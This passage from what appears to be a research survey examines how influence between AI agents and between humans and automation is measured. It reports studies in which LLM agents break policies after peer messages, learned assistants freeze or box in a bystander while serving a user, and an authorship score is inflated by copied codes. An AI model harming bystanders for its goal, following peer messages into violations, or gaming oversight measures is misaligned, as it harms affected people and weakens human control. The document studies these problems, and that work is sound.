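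The measured outcome can also be an action. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) kept the work of three agents fixed in a team of four and varied only what the last agent received before it chose an action. In tasks where that agent already had a safe option, it broke a policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with a neutral message in the same format, and 1.0% with no message. But the real message also raised the success rate in harmless versions of the tasks from 56% to 97%, so the violation rate without a message is low partly because the agent got less done.

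The effect depended on what the message recommended. In a follow-up, the last agent broke the policy in 218 of the 219 cases where the message advised acting directly, but in 21 of those cases when Zhu replaced the message with neutral text. Where the message advised checking a requirement first, the agent broke the policy in none of the 713 cases, compared with 39 with neutral text. An average over all messages would hide the fact that some of them prevented violations.

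Zhu also repeated 192 cases without changing anything, and the action still varied in 14 of them (7.3%). When Zhu changed only the sender's name, the action changed in 60 of 959 cases (6.3%), which is no more than identical reruns might produce.

Gong and colleagues likewise found no clear effect from relabelling a teammate's message as a tool's output. Batra and colleagues, however, found that presenting another agent's answer as the receiver's own earlier one multiplied the odds of the receiver choosing it over the alternative by about two to four. They also separated the reasoning in messages from the final answer. In one model, a peer's reasoning alone multiplied those odds by 3.7, and the answer alone multiplied them by 1.8.

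### What to put in a message's place

The estimated influence of a message depends on what replaces it. In Zhu's main experiment, the real message raised the violation rate by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message, but by 16.4 compared with neutral text. Deleting a message removes both its content and the fact that someone wrote, while replacing it with neutral text removes only the content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates such effects by scoring the same decision under seven conditions, including no message, unrelated text, and a partner's words attributed to the agent itself.

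Removing one message at a time can also miss influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reruns a model four times without a given piece of information and checks whether its original answer still appears. This test counts information as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. If A and C both tell B to approve a refund, deleting either message alone may not change B's decision, even though deleting both would. The analyst has to remove the messages together as well as separately to detect this influence.

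Rerunning a single decision holds the earlier conversation fixed, so it leaves out how a message would have changed what the agents said next. Including that effect requires rerunning the whole exchange. Batra and colleagues compared debates among three agents with runs in which the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. After twelve rounds, on questions where the agents had at first disagreed, the debaters' errors were so closely correlated that the three were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Without messages, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. The comparison shows the effect of communication on the whole group, but not how much of it came from any one agent.

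## Whether the measures separate help, manipulation and coercion

Rerunning an agent with and without a message shows how much the message changed its decision, but not whether the change was good for the agent or why the agent made it. Help, manipulation and coercion are morally very different, yet all three can change an agent's behaviour by the same amount.

### One figure for three kinds of influence

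In the command case, B copies A with probability 0.9, but the reason is left unspecified. Suppose two roads, 0 and 1, lead to B's workplace, and each morning a fair coin flip determines which one is clear and which is blocked. B can't see which is clear. It earns 1 point for taking the clear road and 0 for the blocked one. A names a road, and B takes it with probability 0.9.

In **true advice**, A can see the roads and names the clear one. In **false advice**, A names the blocked road and B believes A. In **threat**, A tosses its own coin to pick a road and fines B 2 points for taking the other.

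In each case A names the two roads equally often and B takes the named road nine times in ten. Transfer entropy, information flow and channel capacity from A to B are therefore all 0.531 bits, A's influence reward is 0.531 bits for either message, and Dahl's measure is 0.8.

The figures in bits come from the KL divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities: 0.9 and 0.1 for someone who knows which road A named, and 0.5 and 0.5 for someone who doesn't. Points, beliefs and fines don't appear in either list, so the divergence measures how far B's behaviour changed, but not how much the change helped or harmed B, how A caused it or whether anyone should accept it. More data would not separate the three cases, because the true probabilities are the same in all of them.

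Recording which road was clear doesn't separate honesty from lying either. A's message shares 1 bit with the state of the roads in both cases, because anyone who knows that A always lies can work out which road is clear as reliably as if A were always honest.

### The argument that influential messages must help

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker can gain influence through messages only by being useful, because a listener that learns from environmental reward alone can ignore any message that doesn't help it.

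The argument holds on average for a listener that has finished learning. Suppose A tells the truth about the roads with probability $q$ and B knows $q$. B can follow the advice or do the opposite, so it can earn the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which is never less than the 0.5 it would earn by guessing. The false advice described above can't keep misleading such a listener, because B would learn to take the other road, and A's lies would then be as useful to B as the truth.

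A's messages can help B on average and still include harmful lies. Suppose the clear road is worth 1 point on nine days out of ten and 5 points on the tenth, and B can't tell the days apart. A is honest on the nine ordinary days and lies on the tenth. Over the ten days, B earns 9 points by always following A, 7 on average by guessing and 5 by always doing the opposite. B should therefore keep following A, even though A misleads it on the day worth the most points.

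The speaker's incentives matter too. In the best Cleanup setting, the policy that chose messages received no reward for apples, so it had no incentive to mislead other agents about them. Jaques and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's theoretical result that speakers convey less information as their interests diverge from their listeners'. A speaker rewarded for collecting apples itself would be a harder test.

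When agents meet only once, a liar has no future influence to lose, and B has to rely on its experience of other speakers. If most strangers are honest, B does well to trust them, and the occasional liar benefits from the trust that honest strangers earned.

Threats are a more serious problem because they can satisfy both premises. B is free to ignore A, and it learns only from its own reward. But once A fines disobedience, B earns 0.3 points a day by following A nine times in ten and −0.5 by ignoring A. The message does help B earn more, since it shows B how to avoid most of the fines, but B would earn 0.5 without A. The argument compares following the message only with ignoring it, so it leaves out the harm done by the fines.

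Agents in Cleanup and Harvest could in principle have used their beams to threaten each other, with a symbol meaning "move or I fire", but nothing in the reported results suggests that they did.

The argument also depends on listeners learning quickly. If A is honest for 100 days and then always lies, a B that judges A on its whole record will keep trusting A for about another 100 days. An agent whose network no longer changes may never stop trusting A. The language models that Gong and colleagues tested abandoned some correct answers after reading a teammate's draft, and they received no training that could have taught them the teammate was unreliable.

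### Adding what the receiver gains or loses

The most direct remedy is to measure B's expected return with and without A. True advice raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, false advice lowers it to 0.1 and the threat lowers it to 0.3. This separates the three cases, but the threat lowers B's return only because B sometimes disobeys and is fined. If B always obeyed, it would earn 0.5, the same as without A, and the measure would show no harm from the threat.

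Wang and colleagues build a comparison of this kind into EDTI, their reward for useful influence on another agent's situation. They call it the value of interaction:

$$\text{VoI}_{A\to B}=\mathbb{E}\left[r_B(s,a)-\bar r_B(s_B,a_B)+\gamma\left(1-\frac{p(s'_B\mid s_B,a_B)}{p(s'_B\mid s,a)}\right)V_B(s')\right]$$

Here $s$ and $a$ cover both agents' states and actions, while $s_B$ and $a_B$ cover only B's. The first difference is B's immediate reward minus the reward B would get for the same state and action of its own, averaged over A's usual behavior. The rest is A's effect on B's next state, weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ and by $V_B(s')$, B's expected return from $s'$.

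The comparison with A's usual behaviour matters. Wang and colleagues also tried adding B's expected return to A's reward without this comparison, which credits A with whatever B achieves by its own exploration. Agents trained that way did not learn to get through the two-room maze, while agents trained with EDTI did. Early in training, however, both rewards and expected returns include a curiosity bonus, so A can also earn credit for leading B somewhere that is new but not otherwise rewarding.

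The value of interaction would detect a fine but miss both kinds of advice, because it holds B's own action fixed, and A's words don't change what B earns on a road it has already chosen. It suits agents that help by opening doors rather than by giving directions. The agents in Wang and colleagues' tasks also shared one team reward, so none of them could gain by harming another.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much worse A could make things for B. Their "1-step adversarial power" is B's expected return if everyone behaves as usual, minus its expected return if A makes the single most damaging move available and then goes back to normal:

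$$\text{power}_{A\to B}=\mathbb{E}[R_B]-\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[R_B\mid A\text{ does }a\text{ once}]$$

In true advice, A's power is 0.8, the highest score, because one lie would cut B's return for the day from 0.9 to 0.1. In false advice, A's power is 0 because A is already doing the worst it can. Li and Dennis give a similar example, in which a player loses about the same large amount whatever the other player does. They count this as no power, since the loss is unavoidable, and note that definitions of blame have similar difficulties.

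The table compares these figures with the measure Pieroth and colleagues use, which is the gap between the best and worst outcomes A could cause for B. The table is based on the assumptions that A chooses only which road to name and that, in the threat case, the fine follows automatically.

| Measure | True advice | False advice | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow from A to B | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
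| Change in B's return because of A | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Best minus worst A could do (Pieroth and colleagues) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1-step adversarial power (Li and Dennis) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Adversarial power is a good measure of an agent's exposure to harm, which is what Li and Dennis wanted, but a poor measure of harm done. They trained pairs of simulated cooks that could each use a private pot or a nearer, shared one. The cooks made the most soup when one of them used the shared pot, but the other could then ruin the soup with a wrong ingredient. In one version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion, with a penalty of 100,000 points. Cooks trained only on the task scored 104.7, and the adversarial power summed over a game averaged about 140,000 over one cook and 242,000 over the other. When Li and Dennis subtracted a small multiple of this power from the reward, the cooks learned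 to stop depending on each other's good behaviour. The power fell to about 138 and 132, and the score fell by a tenth, to 94.2.

A measure in bits can also include reward. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines a "Level of Influence" as the mutual information between an agent's reward and its partner's policy, given the agent's own policy. It measures how much the agent's reward depends on which partner it gets. The value is 0.147 bits whether B is equally likely to meet an honest adviser or a silent partner, or equally likely to meet a liar or a silent partner. The measure still doesn't show whether the partner raised or lowered B's reward, because mutual information does not depend on which outcomes are better.

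Chen and colleagues wanted to predict when training with varied partners is worthwhile, and the sign of the influence doesn't matter for that purpose. In each of four games, they correlated the Level of Influence with the benefit of varied partners across three map sizes, and the correlations averaged 0.85. However, each correlation rests on only three points, and with only six games per pair of policies, small-sample bias could inflate the influence values.

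### Adding the receiver's certainty and options

Because rewards are often unknown, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of help in the agents' policies alone (*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Their motivating example is a maze in which one player steps on a key and unlocks a door beside its partner. The partner, which had been hesitating between two routes, now heads confidently through the door. Unlocking other doors in the maze would give the partner more places to go without bringing it closer to its goal, so having more options isn't always better.

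Their Intended Cooperation Values process the actions in each step one at a time, in a random order. After A's action, they compare the policies of the agents still to act with what they were just before. The score for certainty is the total fall in entropy:

$$\Delta=\sum_j\left[H(A_j\mid s_{\text{before}})-H(A_j\mid s_{\text{after}})\right]$$

A's value is an average over many steps and orders. The method adapts the Shapley value, a game theory rule that divides a team's payoff according to each member's average contribution. A second score, consensus, measures whether two agents would act alike if they swapped places.

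In a game where agents had to gather round an apple to pick it, their certainty about what to do and their expected return mostly rose together. When one agent stood beside the apple, the others could see where to go. In a game of tag, however, the prey became more certain that it should flee as predators closed in, while its expected return fell. Predators helped their teammates by leaving them less certain and keeping their choices open. Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that a rise in certainty can accompany either a positive or a negative contribution.

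The result is the same in the roads example. The average fall in the entropy of B's action equals the mutual information, so it is 0.531 bits whether B is grateful, deceived or afraid. Selmonaj and colleagues call the increase in certainty "instrumental empowerment", but this quantity isn't a channel capacity and has little to do with keeping options open.

### Bystander disempowerment

An agent can also take away options from someone it isn't trying to influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user in a space shared with a bystander. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so other staff struggle to arrange anything.

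They measure the bystander's influence by its "effective empowerment", the realized mutual information between its next $H$ actions and the state that follows. Adding this up over an episode, with later steps discounted, gives

$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(B_{t:t+H-1}\,;S_{t+H}\mid S_t=s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant's policy and $B$ stands for the bystander's actions. Bystander disempowerment is the loss compared with a reference assistant:

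$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{reference}})-J_B(\pi_{\text{learned}})$$

The experiments used an assistant that acted at random as the baseline. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander is disempowered if the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. The proof does little more than add up losses and gains, since it assumes a bound on the gains, but it shows that the cause lies in the assistant's choices, not just the layout.

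The experiments used 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked to their goals by the shortest path, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them arrived. The assistant learned from one of two rewards, the user's empowerment or the user's progress towards an inferred goal. Neither reward included the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the bystander lost influence.

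| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two rewards gave similar results for the weaker assistants and very different results for the stronger ones. When it could freeze the bystander for three steps, the goal-directed assistant did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant's reward was already based on a bystander that moved at random, so that assistant had much less incentive to freeze it.

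Other losses were less deliberate. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander boxed into the corner where it started, because the user never needed to go there. The second case counts as disempowerment because the reference assistant, which moves boxes at random, would sometimes have freed the bystander.

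The rates of 43% to 61% in the middle of the table are weak evidence of a systematic effect, because the definition sets no minimum size for a loss. If the assistants had slightly raised or lowered the bystander's influence at random, about half the layouts would have shown a loss. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence, and the contrast between the two rewards doesn't depend on setting a minimum.

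The estimate also departs from the definition. To calculate influence, the program tries each of the bystander's possible first moves equally often, then has everyone move at random until three steps have passed. The assistant's learned policy therefore affects the estimate only through the situations it has already created. One advantage of weighting the first moves equally is that the estimate doesn't fall merely because the bystander has settled into a habit.

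As a partial remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of a separate set of 110 layouts. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. There is no neutral way to choose how much weight each person should get.

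A measure of influence on actions would not detect the harm to a bystander that keeps walking towards an occupied goal, since its behaviour hasn't changed. Conversely, a measure of lost options would not detect the lie or the threat, because in all three road cases B can still take either road and its choice still determines where it goes.

### Adding the truth of the beliefs induced

Lies have to show up in what B believes. If $q$ is B's own probability for each state of the roads and $w$ is the true state, one can score a message $m$ by

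$$\log_2\frac{q(w\mid m)}{q(w)}$$

This is positive if the message moved B towards the truth and negative if it moved B away from it. If B starts undecided and gives 90% credence to what A says, true advice scores +0.85 bits and false advice −2.32. The threat scores 0, because B learns which road A wants but nothing about which road is clear. The formula has the same form as the local transfer entropy that marked some fish as misinformative, but it uses B's beliefs instead of an outside observer's forecasts.

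The score separates all three cases, but computing it requires knowing what B believes. That is hard to infer from B's actions, since B takes the named road as often out of fear as out of trust. The score is also the same for an honest mistake as for a lie. A true statement can also steer someone without changing any belief about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. The two descriptions are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients agree to the operation more often when they hear the first.

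### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the main accounts into three families, and each would require different evidence.

On one view, manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, often by staying hidden. An experimenter could therefore explain to B exactly how A is trying to influence it, then measure the influence again. Honest advice should still influence B after the explanation, while a trick that relies on concealment should not. But nagging and guilt trips also still work, because the target usually knows what A is doing.

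Another view treats manipulation as trickery that leads people into faulty states of mind. Robert Noggle included false beliefs, misplaced attention and emotions that don't fit the situation, such as the jealousy Iago stirs up in Othello. Scoring such emotions would require a standard for how much guilt or fear a situation deserves, and records of behaviour don't contain one.

The third family treats manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. For example, a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course may take it to avoid upsetting the doctor. A measure of the patient's return could count the doctor's displeasure as a harm to the patient, but the drug might still leave the patient better off overall.

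On all of these accounts, influence that benefits the target can still be manipulative. Suppose a friend uses a guilt trip to stop someone going back to an abusive partner. The person gains, and may even end up more independent, but honest persuasion would arguably have been better. A measure based on return would classify the guilt trip as help.

Some accounts of manipulation also depend on the influencer's state of mind. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators are careless about whether their methods reveal good reasons to the target. On this account, two speakers could send the same message with the same effect, and only one of them would be manipulating. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation has a strict definition and thinks cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. If he is right, no combination of measurements will sharply separate manipulation from other influence.

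### Coercion and the choice of a baseline

According to Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion also sets aside mere disapproval and emotional manipulation. In the road example, a fine changes the value of one of B's options, while a lie changes only B's belief about that value.

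The strength of the influence doesn't distinguish help from coercion. A heavier fine might make B obey 99 times in 100, which would raise the information flow to 0.919 bits, but more convincing advice might have the same effect.

Many accounts instead ask whether the proposal makes the person worse off. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, accounts that focus on the person coerced have dominated since a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, and they compare that person's situation with a baseline from before the threat. The baseline is hard to choose. Suppose A drops the fine and pays B 2 points for each day it obeys. Obeying is still worth 2 points more than disobeying, so B may well behave as before, and the influence is again 0.531 bits. B now earns 2.3 points a day, more than the 0.5 it would earn without A, so this looks like an offer.

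But suppose A had been giving B 2 points every day unconditionally, and now says it will withhold them whenever B disobeys. B's income falls from 2.5 points a day to 2.3, and the same arrangement looks like a threat. Which description is right depends on whether B was entitled to the 2 points, which can't be determined from B's probabilities or income.

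## Measuring how much a human controls an automated system

Governments that use automated weapons usually promise that a person will remain in control. The United Kingdom's policy, for example, is that no offensive system should attack a target without human involvement. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and others have promoted a stronger requirement, "meaningful human control", which according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025) means more than operational authority over a machine. A person can have that authority and still make no difference to what the machine does. If we suppose that a human controls a system to the extent that its output depends on what the human contributes, we can use measures of influence to check how much control the person has.

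### The responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share of responsibility for an output $Z$ as

$$\text{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Y$ stands for everything the automation did, including the data it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about the output that remains once $Y$ is known. Douer and Meyer assume the combined system has no other source of noise, so this remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The share is 0 if the automation completely determines the output, and 1 if the output is independent of the automation.

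Suppose a program recommends approving half of all loan applications, and a clerk overrules it at random on one application in ten. The final decision has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.469 bits remain once the recommendation is known, so the clerk's share is 47%.

The formula has no variable for the human, who gets credit for whatever the automation leaves unexplained. This is convenient because a machine's workings are easier to record than a person's reasoning. The probabilities must stay the same over time, so if the person is still learning the job or getting tired, each period needs a separate calculation.

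### A human with the final word

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that finds objects and classifies each as a target or something that merely resembles one. A human operator always makes the final decision.

1. One object in five is a target.
2. The classifier takes a noisy measurement of the object and labels it a target if the measurement is above a threshold.
3. The operator sees this label, takes an independent noisy measurement of a different property, and decides whether to attack.
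4. The weapon carries out the operator's decision.

The model measures each party's ability to tell targets from other objects by its sensitivity, $d'$. This is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average measurement for targets and the average for other objects. With a threshold midway between the two averages, a party with a sensitivity of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 is right 87% of the time.

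An ideal operator attacks when the measurement is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a target as from something else, where

$$\beta=\frac{1-P}{P}\times\frac{\text{gain from correctly holding fire}}{\text{gain from correctly attacking}}$$

Each gain is the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one. $P$ is the probability of a target given the classifier's label, so the operator needs less evidence to attack after the label "target" and more after the other label. Since the output is simply the operator's decision $X$, the share becomes

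$$\text{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}=\frac{H(X,Y)-H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

When the classifier is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. When the classifier is less than a third as sensitive as the operator, the operator is almost fully responsible. If the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor classifier gives the operator little reason to change a decision.

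These figures assume that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the classifier is, and agrees with its designers about how serious each kind of mistake is. Disagreement can raise the share because it gives the operator reason to discount the classifier's labels. When the classifier is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10% if they use similar thresholds but 40–50% if the thresholds differ more than tenfold.

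The model gives the operator the same share of responsibility whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or attacks unless the operator objects. Douer and Meyer therefore argue that the distinction matters less than people think, but they leave out time pressure, under which one would expect the two arrangements to differ.

### Computed, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on students who played factory inspectors. On each trial, a participant saw a rectangle that represented an item and decided whether the item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Four items in ten were defective, and the penalty for accepting a defective item was twice the penalty for rejecting a good one.

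In the first experiment, 60 students each used a poor system and a good one, for 100 trials each. Douer and Meyer controlled the students' own sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. In the second, 30 students with low sensitivity used two good systems, one of which had a far lower threshold for calling an item defective. That system caught 99.6% of defective items but also gave a red light for 65% of good ones.

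Afterwards, the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. The table compares these ratings with the share computed for an ideal inspector and the share measured from the students' decisions.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Computed share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
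| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3 | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

With the good system, an item that gets a red light has an 82% chance of being defective. An ideal inspector with a sensitivity of 1 rejects 98.1% of these items and 1.3% of those that get a green light. Once the light is known, only 0.115 of the decision's 0.983 bits of entropy remain, which is the 12%.

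Across the six rows, the correlation between computed and measured shares was 0.98, but a correlation ignores any consistent gap between the two. A straight line fitted to the six points predicts a measured share of about 37% where the computed share is zero. The model ranks these situations well but greatly understates how often weak inspectors overrule a strong system.

With the good system, these inspectors reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, but they would have reached 2.3 by always obeying the light. They overruled it too often, so their larger share came with worse decisions.

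How much the students felt they had contributed also correlated with their measured share, at 0.94. But a further analysis suggested that they judged their contribution mainly by how good the system seemed, and less by how much they had actually contributed.

### An operator who should always comply

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. If the signal is false, the detergent ruins the remaining milk.

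When the system gives an alert, it is correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that their own judgment of whether a container was empty was right nine times in ten. Even if an operator suspects after an alert that the container still holds milk, the chance that it is empty is 99.8%. Cleaning it at once then costs about 11 shekels on average, while checking first costs about 748, because an unnecessary check delays production. The best policy is always to obey the alert, which makes the operator's share 0.

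Five employees then judged a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility for the loss, while the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker assigned much more. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal but see a tendency to blame people who were right to trust a machine.

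But the managers had a reasonable argument. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a container normally lasts four hours. The operator could have called the supervisor and asked. The calculation gives zero partly because it treats the operator's information as fixed, so it leaves out any responsibility for failing to find out more. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) address this kind of complaint by asking what would have happened if each party had acted differently and considering what each could be expected to know.

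### Responsibility for a single past event

An accident inquiry usually concerns a single decision, from which entropy can't be calculated. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) keep the original formula for repeated use, with probabilities estimated from records, and add two measures for single events.

The first measures how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. Let $x$ be the probabilities a rational person would assign after combining all the evidence, $x_S$ the probabilities based only on the system's evidence, and $x_H$ those based only on the human's own. The human's share is

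$$\text{Resp}(x)=\frac{D(x,x_S)}{D(x,x_S)+D(x,x_H)}$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities. The share is high when the combined conclusion is close to what the human's evidence alone would suggest.

The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was. It equals $e^{U-U^*}$, where $U$ is the expected value of the chosen action and $U^*$ is the expected value of the best available action, so the best action always scores 1.

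In one example, a system raises an alarm that alone implies a 72% chance of danger. The operator's own observation implies 1%, and the two together imply 8%. The distance from the combined estimate is 0.58 for the alarm's estimate and 0.16 for the operator's, so the operator's share of the information is 79%. The operator ignores the alarm and is wrong. The decision was still fully reasonable, because ignoring the alarm had an expected value of 7.6, against −8.4 for acting on it.

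Separating the quality of a decision from its result is useful, but both measures depend on arbitrary choices. Squaring the distances, which gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, would raise the operator's share from 79% to about 93%. The reasonableness score depends on the unit of value. In one close case that Douer and Meyer describe, the slightly worse action scores 78%, but it would score about 9% if every payoff were ten times as large. The operator's share also describes how a rational person would have weighed the evidence, so an operator who never looked at it and ignored the alarm out of habit would get the same 79%.

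### Coin tosses, joint control and unused vetoes

The original measure gives strange results in several simple cases. For example, an operator with the final word might ignore the machine and toss a coin. The output is then independent of the automation, so the operator gets the highest possible score, 1. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control requires a goal and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The coin-tosser has no goal and senses nothing. A rational operator in Douer and Meyer's model would never behave like this, but real operators can act irrationally and raise their measured share, as the weak inspectors did when they overruled a better system.

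Suppose the human and the machine each supply an independent fair bit, and the output is their exclusive-or. Knowing the machine's bit leaves the output completely uncertain, so the human's share is 1. By symmetry, the machine's share is also 1. If instead both parties always classify correctly from their own evidence, each scores 0, because either one's answer predicts the output. The two scores can therefore add up to 2 or 0 rather than always to 1, although Douer and Meyer describe the measure as a way to divide responsibility between humans and machines.

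A supervisor who could veto everything but always agrees scores 0, as the operator in the cheese factory did. A clerk who reverses every recommendation also scores 0, because the final output can still be predicted perfectly from the machine's recommendation.

Rare vetoes also give a supervisor only a small share. If a machine recommends a strike in half of all cases and a supervisor blocks one recommended strike in a hundred, the supervisor's share is 4%, even if the blocked strikes were exactly the ones that would have killed civilians.

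Finally, the assumption that there is no other noise can fail. If a faulty mechanism reverses the machine's decision one time in ten and the supervisor does nothing, the formula assigns the supervisor a share of 47%.

### What mutual information and capacity would repair

One alternative is the mutual information between the human's choice and the output. Another is the channel capacity from that choice to the output, which measures potential rather than realized influence. In the table, the machine recommends action half the time, and the capacity is calculated for a human who sees the recommendation before choosing.

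| Case | Human share | Mutual information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides by coin toss | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Output is the exclusive-or of two fair bits | 100% | 0 | 1 bit |
| Human decides, and both parties are always right | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Supervisor with a veto always agrees | 0% | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| No working veto, output reversed one time in ten | 47% | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information solves the problem with noise because it counts as human influence only the variation that matches the human's choices. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) uses this approach to define a "degree of control", the fraction of the uncertainty about a system's next state that the control input accounts for. This measure counts only control exercised while the system runs, so it leaves out the choices people made when designing the system. Douer and Meyer's measure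 likewise counts the designers' decisions as part of the automation's contribution.

Measured by mutual information, a human who decides correctly alongside an equally good machine also has control over the output. But a spectator with no influence, whose private verdict always matched the output, would be assigned the same amount. Setting the human's choice from outside removes this error. In *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023), control depends on how much uncertainty about an outcome remains after such an intervention, and intervening on the spectator's verdict would not reduce that uncertainty.

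For the supervisor who always agrees, mutual information depends on how the analyst records the choice. If the options are "approve" and "veto", the choice never varies, so mutual information is 0 bits. If the analyst records the same behaviour as "strike" and "don't strike", the choice always matches the output, so mutual information is 1 bit. Capacity avoids this problem because it includes the vetoes the supervisor could have used. It is 0.5 bits because a veto changes the output only when the machine recommends a strike.

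However, capacity is the same for a supervisor who reads every file and one who approves them all unread. It reflects the human's authority to intervene, not whether the human has the time or knowledge to do so well. A low human share with a high capacity could mean either justified trust or neglect.

Neither alternative solves the problem of a human who decides by tossing a coin, because the coin really does determine the output. To identify such a case, an analyst would have to measure the information that passes from the human's evidence to the output, which is zero for a coin-tosser. The alternatives also can't divide a joint effect such as the exclusive-or, where all the information is synergy. All three measures miss the importance of a rare but vital veto because they don't account for what is at stake.

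### How much of a text the human contributed

Researchers have also used information to measure how much a person contributed to text written with a language model. Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed a score that compares how surprising the text is to a model with and without the person's prompt:

$$\phi=1-\frac{\text{surprisal of the text given the prompt}}{\text{surprisal of the text alone}}$$

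Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. If it falls from 100 to 40 when the model sees the prompt, the human contribution is 60%. This score credits the human only with what the prompt explains, which suits language models because they choose words partly at random. Douer and Meyer instead credit the human with whatever the machine doesn't explain. The score falls as expected when people supply less, from a full draft to a summary, a title or just a subject, and it matches 96% of human judgments about which of two texts had more human input.

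*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) describes a simple way to manipulate the measure. Amin, Lu and Yin added eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to a prompt and asked the model to copy them into a news article. The codes are almost impossible to guess without the prompt and almost certain with it, so they get nearly full credit. With Llama-3.1-8B, an article written from a title and eight codes scored higher than one written from a summary of the key ideas.

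They also kept each text fixed and changed only what the scoring model was shown, to rule out differences between texts. Across 300 articles and seven models, showing the matching codes raised the score of all 2,100 texts, by an average of 32 to 51 percentage points depending on the model. Showing different codes in the same format raised scores less, so 16 to 29 of those points came from exact copying. When one model had worked the codes into its articles, the same articles averaged 85% human if the scoring model was given the whole prompt and 15% if it was given the prompt without the codes.

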